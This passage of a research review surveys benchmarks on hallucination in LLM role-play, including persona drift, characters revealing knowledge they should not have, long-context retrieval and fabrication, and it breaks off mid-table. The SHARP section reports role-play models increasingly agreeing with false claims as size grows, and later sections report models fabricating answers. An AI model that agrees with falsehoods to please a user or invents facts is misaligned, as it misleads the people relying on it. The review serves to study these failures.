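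### Role-play quality and reliability

A reply earns three points if the judge strongly prefers it to GPT-4.1's, one point if the preference is moderate, and half a point if the two tie. The role-play score is the percentage of the maximum points earned, so a model that tied every comparison would score about 17%.

Quality improved with size more clearly than accuracy did. Qwen3's English scores were 13.4 at 8B, 14.8 at 32B and 22.8 at 235B. In Chinese they were 45.6, 63.1 and 60.0. Between the 8B and 235B models, scores rose more for established characters than for synthesized ones, by 10.9 points versus 7.5 in English and 16.8 versus 11.5 in Chinese. This would be expected if larger models remember more of the books, although the gains for synthesized characters show that memory isn't the only benefit.

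Wu and colleagues report a trade-off between role-play quality and reliability, which they define as 100 divided by the hallucination rate. They describe a Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both measures. On the Chinese test, GPT-4o made very few errors but scored 24.5 for role-play, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.4 but made more errors.

Such a frontier exists for any group of models, so it doesn't show that better role-play causes more errors. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 made fewer errors than any Qwen3 model, with or without reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 had half of R1's role-play score and made more than twice as many errors. In English, o3 had the highest role-play score and the lowest rate of factual errors, and made only two more context errors than GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that o3 partly breaks the pattern.

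Their definition of reliability also exaggerates small differences between accurate models. GPT-4o made 7 factual errors in Chinese, which gives it a reliability of 108. Three more errors would have reduced that to 75. Qwen3 8B with reasoning made 75 errors, and three more would have lowered its reliability only from 10.1 to 9.7.

The best evidence for the trade-off comes from turning on reasoning in Qwen3. For the 235B model, this raised the English role-play score from 22.8 to 31.7 but also increased errors. One possible reason is that vivid lines contain more specific details than bland ones, which gives the judge more to prefer but also gives the model more chances to be wrong.

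### Long conversations

FURINA-Bench scores one reply at a time. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) extended conversations with eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, to more than 100 rounds. It tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: Gemma 3 (4B and 27B), Qwen3 (4B and 30B) and Llama-Nemotron (8B and 49B). In some conversations the user interviewed the character about itself, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe.

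Luz de Araujo and colleagues had an LLM judge score how well each reply fitted the character's background and style, and whether the model stayed in character. All three scores fell as the conversations went on, particularly when the user made ordinary requests, and the replies became more like those of the same model without a persona. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost a significant amount.

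These scores measure how recognizable a character remains, not how much a model invents. A model that has returned to its usual assistant role may invent less, because it no longer has to describe the character's past.

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* that larger models change more. The researchers had two copies of the same model discuss 36 personal questions that psychologists had used to create closeness between strangers. After every 12 questions, the models filled in questionnaires with a total of 40 scales on personality, relationships, motivation and emotion. Choi and colleagues considered a scale stable if they found no statistically significant change.

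| Family | Model | Stable scales (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70B | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405B | 7 |
| Mixtral | 8x7B | 27 |
| Mixtral | 8x22B | 19 |
| Qwen2 | 7B | 20 |
| Qwen2 | 72B | 16 |

None of the models in this comparison had a persona. The small ones often replied that they were AI systems or gave general explanations, while the large ones described imaginary lives and feelings. Choi and colleagues think these invented details influenced later answers. If so, the small models were more stable partly because they had hardly any personal history to contradict.

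Choi and colleagues tested assigned personas only with GPT-4o and the largest Llama model, so they couldn't compare model sizes under the usual conditions of role-play. The Llama model was stable on 7 scales without a persona and on 10 or 16 with one, depending on the type of persona. GPT-4o was stable on 5 scales without a persona and on 2 or 6 with one.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Larger models may be better at staying in an assigned character and also more likely to make one up when they have none.

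### Shorter tests of consistency

PersonaGym, first released in 2024, was an early benchmark of how well models keep to a persona. According to *Beyond Recall* (2026), it covered ten models, 200 personas and 10,000 questions. GPT-4.1 tied with Llama 3 8B, a far less capable model in general. Scores depend mainly on consistent voice and preferences, which a small model can maintain without getting every biographical detail right.

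Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, measured whether a model shows an assigned trait, such as happiness or a political outlook, across essays, social media posts, surveys and conversations. Their score is 0 if every response shows the same trait and 1 if the responses are evenly split. Averaged over four kinds of persona, it fell from 0.39 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.25 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only to 0.24 for Llama 3.3 70B. The score doesn't measure whether invented facts stay the same, so a teacher persona could be happy in every response but claim to have a different number of children each time.

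CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark, includes a separate score for avoiding hallucinated knowledge, where higher is better. *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 3B and 14B on this score under five methods of prompting or steering. The 14B model scored 0.07 to 0.38 points higher under four methods, but 3.37 against the 3B model's 3.40 under the fifth. It scored higher on knowledge accuracy under all five. The choice of method changed the 3B model's hallucination score by up to 0.67 points, more than the larger size did under any method.

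### Characters who accept false claims

A character can also make an error by agreeing with another character's false claim. *SHARP* (Kong, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tests this by having another character make a true or false common-sense claim and ask the main character for approval. For example, Ron might tell Harry Potter something absurd, and then Draco Malfoy might say the same. The researchers count a false claim as accepted if the main character agrees with it or stays neutral.

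Kong and colleagues trained Qwen1.5 models with 4B, 7B and 14B parameters to role-play. Before this training, the models accepted 13.7%, 19.3% and 10.6% of the false English claims, respectively. Afterwards, acceptance rose with model size, while the overall error rate fell. The two trends could coexist because the error rate excludes neutral replies and includes true claims, which the larger models rejected less often. Kong and colleagues attribute the growing agreement to training that encourages models to follow the user's lead.

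The same tendency might lead a larger model to accept a doctor's false assumption about the woman's gallbladder, but *SHARP* doesn't test this directly because the claims it uses are about general knowledge. Across the models tested, characters accepted more false claims from friends than from enemies, and *SHARP* treats some agreement of this kind as good role-play.

### Training data and capacity

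Wu and colleagues infer that hallucination in role-play comes mainly from training data, not limited capacity, because Qwen3's error rates don't fall steadily with size. Their results suggest that adding parameters to Qwen3 did little to reduce errors, but can't establish that training data is the main cause, because the researchers didn't vary it while keeping the size fixed. Reasoning mode also changed Qwen3's error rates considerably at the same size.

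FURINA-Bench includes one pair of models that comes closer to a test. CoSER-70B is Llama 3.1 70B with further training on dialogue from novels. It made 37 errors on the English test, and the original made 36. Its role-play score was 9.5, compared with 12.3 for the original. In this case, adding role-play data neither reduced errors nor improved quality.

Other comparisons show larger effects of training. Neeko and Pygmalion are both role-play models built from LLaMA 2 7B. In *SHARP*, Neeko accepted 11.9% of false claims and Pygmalion 75.9%, compared with 83.8% for the original model. The two role-play models differ in both training method and data, so the gap between them can't be attributed to data alone. But the gap is much larger than any difference between the three sizes of Qwen1.5 before role-play training.

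*AdaMARP* (2026) reports that training on three existing role-play datasets generally lowered the role-play quality of Qwen2.5 7B. By contrast, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that a 1.9B model trained to play characters scored 3.109 on CharacterEval, compared with 3.110 for Baichuan2 7B and 3.006 for the original GPT-4. The 1.9B model's score for character consistency was 2.676, slightly below both of theirs. Training can make up for much of a difference in size, but these quality scores don't show which data would reduce invented persona facts.

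### Why sizes are hard to compare

GPT-4o and o3 made the fewest errors on FURINA-Bench in English, but OpenAI hasn't published their sizes, so outsiders can't tell whether size contributed to this result.

Even a published size can be ambiguous. Qwen3 235B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for each token, while Qwen3 32B uses all of its parameters. If we order the three Qwen3 models by active parameters, the 235B model is in the middle, and context errors fall with size in Chinese (6.67%, 6.18%, 5.10%) and rise with size in English (2.91%, 4.04%, 5.49%). Choi and colleagues classified the Mixtral models by their active parameters, 13 billion and 39 billion, although both have several times as many in total.

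Models from the same family can also differ in their training. Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B largely to imitate its bigger models, but gave the 32B and 235B versions longer reinforcement learning. The three Llama models that Reusens and colleagues compared come from different releases, and in *PatientSim* changing the release mattered about as much as changing the size.

Comparisons between model families are even harder to interpret. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found that OLMo 2 7B simulated demographic groups better than Llama 3.3 70B. Because the two models also differ in developer, training data and methods, this result doesn't show that the smaller size helped.

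Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with 70B avoids most of these problems. Meta released the two models together and trained them on largely the same data, and both use all their parameters for every token. They are also the pair in which the larger model made fewer errors on both FURINA-Bench and *PatientSim*.

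## Knowledge the character should not have

The knowledge that helps a larger model play Hermione Granger includes things she can't know yet, such as how the last book ends. If she tells Harry about that ending in their first year at school, she is using out-of-scope knowledge. Someone checking her statement against the books would find the error only if they also checked when she could have learned it. In 2024, Jaewoo Ahn and colleagues built TimeChara, an early benchmark for such cases that places characters at a particular point in their story.

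### Why size might make it worse

The argument that larger models are more prone to this error rests on three claims:

1. A larger model knows more that the character doesn't.
2. Playing the character leaves this knowledge in place, so the model has to hold it back, and it sometimes fails.
3. A larger model is not so much better at holding knowledge back that it makes up for knowing more.

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem, the competence paradox, in which developers train a model to be broadly capable and then ask it to play a pupil who understands only part of a subject. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), models struggle to "unknow" things for a persona both before and after instruction tuning.

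The claim that larger models know more is the safest of the three. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy on difficult factual questions clearly rose with the number of parameters. But extra knowledge matters only when it comes up in conversation. Knowing more maritime law doesn't make it harder for a model to play the woman with chest pain, and a small model may already know enough about troponin to give her an implausible remark.

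### Recognizing a limit and respecting it

*CHARM*, published in September 2026, tests the claim that models fail to hold knowledge back. It uses 40 real and fictional characters, eight from each of five regions: the US and UK, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. The models play the 20 historical characters, who include Confucius and Don Quixote. Some questions are about 30 later inventions, such as the smartphone, and others are about the 20 contemporary characters, whom the historical ones could not have heard of.

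The researchers tested each limit with two questions, asked in separate conversations. For example, they asked a model playing William Shakespeare, "Do you know Beth Harmon?" Harmon is the chess prodigy in the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*, so he should say no. They also asked who taught her to play chess and offered five answers. The true answer is Mr. Shaibel, the custodian at her orphanage, but Shakespeare should choose "I cannot answer that question".

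| | Shakespeare declines to name her teacher | Shakespeare names a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| He says he doesn't know Beth Harmon | He recognizes the limit and respects it | He recognizes the limit but breaks it |
| He says he knows her | He respects the limit without recognizing it | He neither recognizes nor respects it |

The next table gives the results for six models. The last two columns show how often a model recognized a limit in one conversation and broke it in the other.

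| Model | Recognized the limit | Abstained correctly | Broke a recognized limit, later inventions | Broke a recognized limit, outside figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 65.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 6.8% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 41.0% | 60.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 18.0% | 53.3% |
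| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 18.2% | 30.1% |

Across both kinds of question, the rate of breaking a recognized limit ranged from 24.7% for Qwen3 8B to 72.1% for GPT-4o. In all six models this was more common than failing both probes, so most errors came from breaking a limit the model could identify when asked. Qwen3 8B recognized the fewest limits but had the second-highest abstention rate, so one probe alone would have ranked it last and the other near the top.

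GPT-5.5 almost never broke a recognized limit on a character's knowledge when the question was about an invention, but it usually did when the question was about a person the character should not know. The researchers suggest that facts about a particular person are harder to suppress than general modern concepts. The wording may also matter. "What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies?" is about Shakespeare's own life, and answering it requires making up a phone for him, while the question about Beth Harmon's teacher has a true answer and resembles a quiz question.

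The researchers tested recognition of outside figures with only 80 yes-or-no questions. They paired these with 732 multiple-choice questions, so one mistaken "yes" can affect about nine pairs.

GPT-4o's rate of correct abstention on outside figures rose from 10.4% to 80.6% when it had just answered, in the same conversation, whether the character knew the person. The researchers caution that the model may only have been staying consistent with its previous answer. Such consistency would still help a user, but few real conversations begin with a character denying knowledge of the next topic.

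### How much real knowledge escaped

A model that goes beyond its character's knowledge may pick a false answer. To find out whether a model had revealed something it knew, the researchers took cases in which it recognized that a figure was unknown to its character but still chose the true answer. They then asked the same question with the model playing that figure. If it could name Beth Harmon's chess teacher when playing Harmon, they concluded that it knew the fact and had failed to suppress it when playing Shakespeare.

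The middle column below is calculated from the published rates and counts.

| Model | True answers, out of 732 questions | Share of answers that broke a recognized limit | Knew the fact when playing the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 | 11% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 519 | 81% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 388 | 95% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 243 | 54% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 234 | 60% | 80.8% |
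| Qwen3 8B | 101 | 46% | 50.5% |

Guessing among five options would be right 20% of the time, so even Qwen3 8B had learned many of these facts. GPT-4o abstained least often, but nearly nine in ten of the answers it gave after recognizing a limit were false. In those false answers, it invented facts rather than revealing knowledge the character should not have. The three small open models also gave many false answers, so the fact that they revealed fewer true facts than GPT-5.5 does not necessarily mean they showed more restraint.

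The regional results fit the idea that models have more trouble withholding information when they have more of it. On average, models broke recognized limits more often with characters from Spain (58.5%), the US and UK (50.2%) and China (48.6%) than with those from Indonesia (39.7%) and Korea (38.9%). The researchers suspect that models have more information about the better-documented characters. Contrary to this pattern, GPT-5.5 did best with the English-speaking characters and Qwen3 8B did worst with the Korean ones. The questions about outside figures also differed by region, so some sets may have been harder than others.

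*Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test because it varied the information available to a character. It used 4,386 questions about eight novels, including questions the character could answer and questions the character could not. Inspector Lestrade, for instance, shouldn't confirm a deduction that Sherlock Holmes made at Baker Street when Lestrade wasn't there. Without any passages from the novel, characters answered 36.4% of the permitted questions correctly and refused 38.2% of the others. When software retrieved relevant passages and added them to the prompt, correct answers rose to 63.8% and correct refusals fell to 10.0%.

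More information did mean more leakage here. But a model may reasonably treat passages in its prompt as material it should use, while nothing similar signals that it should use its parametric knowledge.

A model's knowledge can also affect the answers of a character who denies having it. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told personas that they had never heard of a real product or organization, such as the supplement psyllium husk. Two models, asked about 24 such items, 96 times each, never claimed to know one. In a larger experiment with five models, personas given the same instruction rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented names of similar form, such as "Psyllyer humb".

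The effect is small compared with the gap of at least 2.8 points between good and bad items for expert personas, and it may arise only because real names sound better than made-up ones. Still, a test that only checks for abstention would miss it.

### Characters asked about events after their death

In *Concept Incongruence*, Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked them about US presidents. They expected a character to answer questions about the time before its death and abstain from questions about anything later. They acknowledge that some users might prefer a Marilyn Monroe who can discuss the present, in which case she should answer everything as accurately as the model does without a role.

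None of the models consistently abstained when asked about events after the character's death. Llama 3.1 8B abstained 18.7% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%, and Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1 nano less than 3%. Llama often declined and then answered anyway. Playing Marie Curie, it said she didn't know who the 46th president was, so she asked her husband, who told her it was Joe Biden. All four models answered every question correctly without a role, but three of them got about 8% of their answers wrong in character.

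To find the cause, Bai and colleagues then trained simple classifiers to tell from Llama's activations whether a person was dead or alive. These were almost always right when the prompt only asked about the person, but only about 85% accurate when Llama played the person. Other classifiers, for telling whether the person was alive in a given year, did worse the closer that year was to the person's death, whether or not Llama was playing the person. This may explain why abstention increased gradually after a character's death instead of all at once.

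Role-play also shifted the dates that could be read from the activations. For questions about presidential terms, the root-mean-square error grew from 2.6 to 10.8 years in Llama and from 2.2 to 5.4 years in Gemma, though the order of events stayed largely intact. On yes-or-no questions about when artworks came out, Llama's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 38.6%.

A stricter prompt gave the character's year of death and told the model to compare it with the date of the event. Abstention on questions about events after the character's death rose by 75.5 percentage points for Llama and 66.1 for Gemma, but accuracy on the questions they answered dropped by another 6.5 and 8.1 points. The models could withhold knowledge when the prompt spelled out the limit, but became less reliable about what the character was allowed to know.

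Llama 3.1 8B has trouble here, although it recognized 94.1% of the limits in *CHARM*. A model can infer that Shakespeare didn't know about smartphones from a rough idea of when he lived, but to decide whether Monroe could know who was president in 1965, it has to compare that year with her death in 1962.

### Smaller and larger models compared

*CHARM* can't show whether size makes leakage worse. It tests only six models, and the developers of three haven't published their sizes. Two of those three, GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, come from OpenAI, but without their sizes we can't use them to compare a smaller model with a larger one. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B have about the same number of parameters, yet their rates of correct abstention differ by 22 points. The multiple-choice format also includes a refusal among the options, whereas in free conversation a model playing Shakespeare would have to come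 up with a reply like "Who is she?" on its own.

In *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (2024, published at EMNLP 2025), Zhang, Nie and colleagues tested smaller and larger models from the same families and let them reply freely. The study uses 990 questions, each with a built-in error, addressed to nine well-known characters. Half contain a mistake the character should correct, such as the wrong name for Beethoven's violin teacher. The other half mention something the character couldn't know. For example, Martin Luther King Jr. is asked whether his father created the programming language Python.

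King should respond to the Python question with confusion or a refusal. Llama 3 8B instead had him deny being the son of "Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language", with no sign that the name or the language puzzled him. The researchers count this as a failure, a stricter standard than most users would apply.

On questions beyond the character's knowledge, the success rate rose from 58.2% for Llama 3 8B to 65.0% for the 70B version, and from 30.2% for Qwen2 7B to 59.7% for the 72B version. The larger models also corrected more of the ordinary mistakes, which suggests that they knew more about the characters and so had more to hold back. They still did better, contrary to the argument that knowing more makes this harder. Two Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to reason showed no such gain (40.8% at 7B and 38.4% at 32B).

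Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, found the opposite trend among smaller models. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse. The prompt contains their words, but the character doesn't speak Spanish. A companion then asks what they said. Each scene has a twin with a different object and place, and the score for a reply is

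D = I(target) − I(foil),

where I(target) is 1 if the reply names the object or place hidden in its own scene, and I(foil) is 1 if it names one from the twin. Lucky guesses cancel out on average. A mean of 100 points indicates that every reply gave the secret away.

The mean across 11 open models was 66.7 points, although in a separate check ten of them usually answered correctly that the character couldn't understand the speech. *CHARM* reports a similar gap between recognizing what a character shouldn't know and keeping it out of the reply. In one reply, a character revealed the topic of the conversation while claiming not to understand it: "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying."

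Leakage rose within the Qwen3.5 family from 13.9 points at 0.8B to 82.7 at 9B. In Gemma 4 it rose from 12.8 points in the smallest version to 69.7 at 12B, then fell to 45.7 at 31B. Five of the six commercial models stayed at or below 9 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, reached 71.2.

Very small models may leak little because they can't translate the sentence or work out which part answers the question. Leakage could then grow as models get better at using what they read, and shrink again once they can reliably follow the restriction. This pattern would reconcile these results with the gains from 7B or 8B to about 70B, but the evidence for the later decrease comes from only one Gemma model. That model's result also depends heavily on the prompt. In another set of scenes, changing only the layout of the scene information raised its leakage of unheard speech from 0 to about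 60 points.

The secret in these scenes is in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of knowing more facts from training. Removing the secret from the prompt stopped the leak, but facts learned in training can't be removed this way.

Simulated pupils can also show skills they should lack. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, collected moments when a simulated child showed understanding that its profile ruled out, then replayed them with several OpenAI models. More capable models generally repeated the error less often, but more reasoning didn't consistently help. All the replayed cases were GPT-5.3-chat's failures, which biases the comparison against that model. Its error rate on subtraction problems was 61.7% when the prompt contained only the teacher's question and 90.0% when it included the earlier conversation.

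Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, reached a different conclusion with reading tests. Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 answered 68.7% of the questions correctly, while six models playing a typical fifth-grader scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. The more capable models tended to be further from the children, with GPT-4o mini scoring 95.8% and GPT-5.4 scoring 97.4%. But the models differed from each other by less than 3 points, and even the lowest-scoring one was about 27 points above the children, so choosing it would not give a developer a realistic fifth-grader.

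## Whether long inputs explain the errors of small models

The smaller models in *PatientSim* more often contradicted information in their prompt. This differs from the problem of characters who know too much, where the model uses information it should have held back. Kyung and colleagues suggest that smaller models have a limited capacity to process long inputs. They think this likely caused the errors about stated facts and may have caused the less plausible additions, but they did not test this by varying the length of the input.

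Long inputs can explain the errors of small models only if small models use long inputs less well than large ones, a patient interview is long enough for this to matter, and the models contradict the profile because they fail to find the relevant part of it. In that case, a medical school could keep a small model and give it shorter profiles, which would help little if the errors had another cause.

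### Advertised and usable length

A model may not reliably use all the text that fits in its advertised context window. In the simplest test of this, called needle-in-a-haystack, researchers hide a sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask the model about it. By 2024 most models scored almost perfectly.

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (*RULER*, 2024) gave 17 models harder tasks, such as finding several hidden values at once or following a chain of assignments (X1 is 12345, X2 equals X1, and so on). They called a length effective if the model scored higher at that length than Llama 2 7B did at 4,000 tokens. Every model had an advertised limit of at least 32,000 tokens, but only half met this standard at 32,000. Larger models tended to do better.

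Those models are now old, but the gap between advertised and usable length persists. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open models at lengths of up to 200K tokens. GLM 4.6 answered 93% of questions correctly at 32K, 86% at 128K and 38% at 200K, a length it officially supports. Llama 3.2 3B scored 43% at 32K, which is better than GLM 4.6 at 200K. Qwen3 Next 80B, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, fell from 94% at 32K to 83% at 200K, the smallest loss among the 11 models tested at all three lengths.

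### Wording, distractors and position

A fact in a long text is easier to find when the question repeats its wording. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) tests models on questions that don't. In one example, the text says that a character named Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki, where the museum is. At 32K tokens, 11 models scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts, and GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. The Llama models, including both sizes of Llama 3.1 used in *PatientSim*, declined at much shorter lengths.

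| Model | Short texts (up to 1K) | 2K | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7% | 54.4% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.5% | 81.8% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.7% | 85.0% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3% | 87.4% | 81.5% |

These scores are good evidence that small models use longer inputs less well, but length accounts for only part of the difference. The 8B model was 18 points behind the 70B model from the same release on short texts, and about 27 points behind at 4K. Some of the short-text gap may come from missing knowledge. According to Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a report from a text-retrieval company, 72.4% of the question pairs in *NoLiMa* require outside facts such as the location of the museum, and a larger model is more likely to know them.

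Modarressi and colleagues attribute the decline to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. In a single attention step, token i receives the weight

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where sᵢ is a score for how well the token matches what the model is looking for. The weights add up to 1, so each additional token takes a share. Suppose the word "penicillin" scores 5 points higher than every other token. It then gets 33% of the weight among 300 other tokens, 5% among 3,000 and 0.5% among 30,000. If a question that repeats the profile's wording increases the lead to 10 points, the shares become 99%, 88% and 42%. Real models combine many such steps and can learn to separate the scores further, so these numbers only illustrate why direct questions hold up better in long texts.

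Results for small models in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) fit this account. With inputs of 4K tokens, Qwen2.5 7B scored 86.4% on a task with direct questions and 36.7% on *NoLiMa*. At 32K tokens, its score fell by 9 points on the direct questions and 20 on *NoLiMa*. The paper's technique, which uses the question to adjust how the model encodes token positions, raised the *NoLiMa* score at 4K to 56.5%, so the model could use many of the facts it had previously missed.

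Distractors, which are statements that resemble the answer, also lower accuracy. Chroma's researchers asked 18 models for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. The correct answer was to write every week. Accuracy fell when they added one similar statement, such as a professor's advice to write every day, and fell further when they added four. Distractors lowered accuracy more in longer texts. With distractors present, Claude models often replied that the text contained no answer, whereas GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

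*UNREAL* (2026) confirms that the kind of extra text matters. It compared passages that software had retrieved as relevant to the question with the same number of random passages. The input always contained the answer as well, but scores on *NoLiMa* fell more with the retrieved passages. A patient's profile is full of details that resemble the answer to a question. If it lists a hernia repair in 2011 and a hip replacement in 2018, the year of one operation is a distractor in a question about the year of the other.

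The effect of position is less consistent. Roig cites an earlier paper, "Lost in the Middle", which found that models have trouble with information in the middle of a long text. Chroma placed its hidden sentence at 11 positions and found no notable difference, but the test was a simple retrieval task.

### Finding facts and inventing them

A model can be good at finding what a document says and still make things up when the document has no answer. To measure both, Roig generated documents from a database, so that the correct response to every question was known. Some questions were about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, or about a field that one document left out. Any specific answer to these was a fabrication. Answering such questions resembles playing a patient under a rule against adding to the profile.

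The table gives results for two families. Roig did not test the Qwen2.5 models at 128K.

| Model | Found stated facts, 32K | Fabricated, 32K | Fabricated, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 40.0% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 53.0% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.1% | 26.5% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82.9% | 25.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.3% | 22.1% | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94.4% | 21.4% | – |

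Larger models found stated facts more reliably in both families. But fabrication fell only slightly with size in Qwen2.5, and Llama 3.1 70B fabricated more than the 8B model. In *PatientSim*, larger models also contradicted the profile less but didn't consistently invent less. Training can affect fabrication more than size does. The original Qwen3 4B fabricated answers to 57.4% of the questions without an answer, compared with 25.9% for a later version of the same size.

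Longer inputs hurt the larger Llama models more than the small one. As inputs grew from 32K to 128K tokens, overall accuracy fell by 10 points for the 8B model, 28 for the 70B model and 26 for the 405B model. The larger models started with higher accuracy, but at 128K the 70B model was slightly less accurate than the 8B one (42% against 44%). The 8B model's lower fabrication rate at 128K isn't a sign of better judgment, because it also found fewer answers overall. At temperature 0, 14% of its replies ran to the output limit, which Roig attributes to endless repetition.

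Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which has a commercial interest in document systems, and nobody has repeated the study with a different test. The study's exact rates may also depend heavily on the setup. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), an earlier run of the same kind of test, reported fabrication rates for Qwen3 Next of 40.9% at 32K and 9.6% at 128K. In the later study, the model's rates were 7.0% and 8.0%.

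### How long a patient interview is

Even the shortest documents in Roig's study are far longer than an interview in *PatientSim*. Kyung and colleagues published their prompt and average sentence lengths, which allow a rough estimate. The instructions, field labels and persona description come to about 770 words, and the patient's details add perhaps 150 to 450. Kyung and colleagues kept these details short by excluding records with more than 350 words on the present illness or more than 80 on medical history, limiting patients to 15 medications, and condensing the notes into short phrases.

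With Llama 3.3 70B, an average interview contained 42 patient sentences in about 15 replies. Depending on the persona, the patient's sentences averaged roughly 9 to 11 words and the doctor's turns 26 to 31 words. The table uses an assumed rate of 1.3 tokens per word, or 1.5 for the patient's details because they include drug names and lists.

| Part of the input | Words | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, labels and persona description | 770 | 1,000 |
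| Patient's details | 150–450 | 225–675 |
| Conversation by the end | 770–950 | 1,000–1,235 |
| Total | 1,690–2,170 | 2,225–2,910 |

The model therefore reads fewer than 3,000 tokens even at the end of an average interview, or about 2% of Llama 3.1's advertised 128K window. The smaller models' interviews weren't longer, either. Llama 3.1 8B produced 34 patient sentences per interview and the 70B version 37, while the small Qwen2.5 model produced 30 and the large one 35.

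Whether 3,000 tokens is long depends on the questions. Hsieh and colleagues chose their tasks partly because most models did reasonably well on them at 4K tokens. On *NoLiMa*, though, Llama 3.1 8B had lost nearly a third of its short-text score by 2K. Most questions in *PatientSim* probably share wording with the patient's profile, because the doctor model is instructed to ask about allergies, medications and family history, and the profile uses almost the same headings. For example, "Do you have any allergies?" closely matches the heading of the line that lists penicillin. A question like "Could I give you amoxicillin?" shares no words with that line, so answering it requires knowing that the two drugs are related.

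*PatientSim* scored, on a four-point scale, how closely each interview matched the patient's profile. The gap between small and large models was widest for previous medical history in both model families, at 0.24 points for Llama 3.1 and 0.18 for Qwen2.5. This might be an effect of position, because medical history is in the middle of the profile, after social history and before the current visit. But it may also be harder to report than occupation or marital status, because it can list many conditions.

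The three Llama models also rank in the same order on *NoLiMa* and *PatientSim*. Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest at 4K and contradicted its profile most, followed by Llama 3.1 70B and then Llama 3.3 70B. This fits the long-input explanation, but three models are a small sample, and a general improvement in ability would produce the same order. Roig's results fit the explanation less well. At 32K, Llama 3.3 70B found only 80.5% of stated facts, fewer than Llama 3.1 70B, although it contradicted its patients' profiles half as often in *PatientSim*.

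### Contradictions without missing information

A model can contradict a profile even if it has found the relevant line. Some of Llama 3.3 70B's contradictions came from inconsistent records, in which a medicine or device appeared in the patient's history but was missing from the structured list. A model playing the patient could repeat the history correctly and still contradict the list.

#### Weak instruction following

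The *PatientSim* prompt contains 13 rules of conduct. Some apply only to certain personas, such as the rules that let a patient deny medical information or confuse details. The calm patients in the test of facts had no reason to say anything false under these rules, but a model that follows conditional instructions poorly might apply them anyway and have a patient deny an illness that the model had read about correctly.

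Role-play can also make what a model says differ from what it recognizes, as *CHARM* shows. The method of writing the reply can matter too. With the three-stage method that Jiang and colleagues used, Qwen2.5 7B did as well as the 72B model, so the small model could apparently use the same record better than its ordinary replies suggested.

#### Typical associations

A profile may describe somebody unusual, such as a 70-year-old woman who takes no medication. If the doctor asks what she takes every morning, the model may have her mention blood-pressure pills because people her age often take them. Long inputs could make this error more likely. In *RULER*, Hsieh and colleagues observed that several models relied more on parametric knowledge, which is learned in training, as the input grew. Input length and the association between age and medication would then both contribute to the error, and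 a count of contradictions couldn't show how much each contributed.

#### Losing track of earlier statements

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models' memory of past observations in artificial settings where software can compute every correct answer. In one setting, a model moves through a grid of rooms and objects. In another, it reads a record, up to 60,000 characters long, of an AI agent's work on a computer. Some questions are about values in the current observation, and others require the model to combine or update values from earlier observations.

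GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini offer a comparison within one family, though OpenAI hasn't published their sizes. The table gives their error rates.

| Question | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
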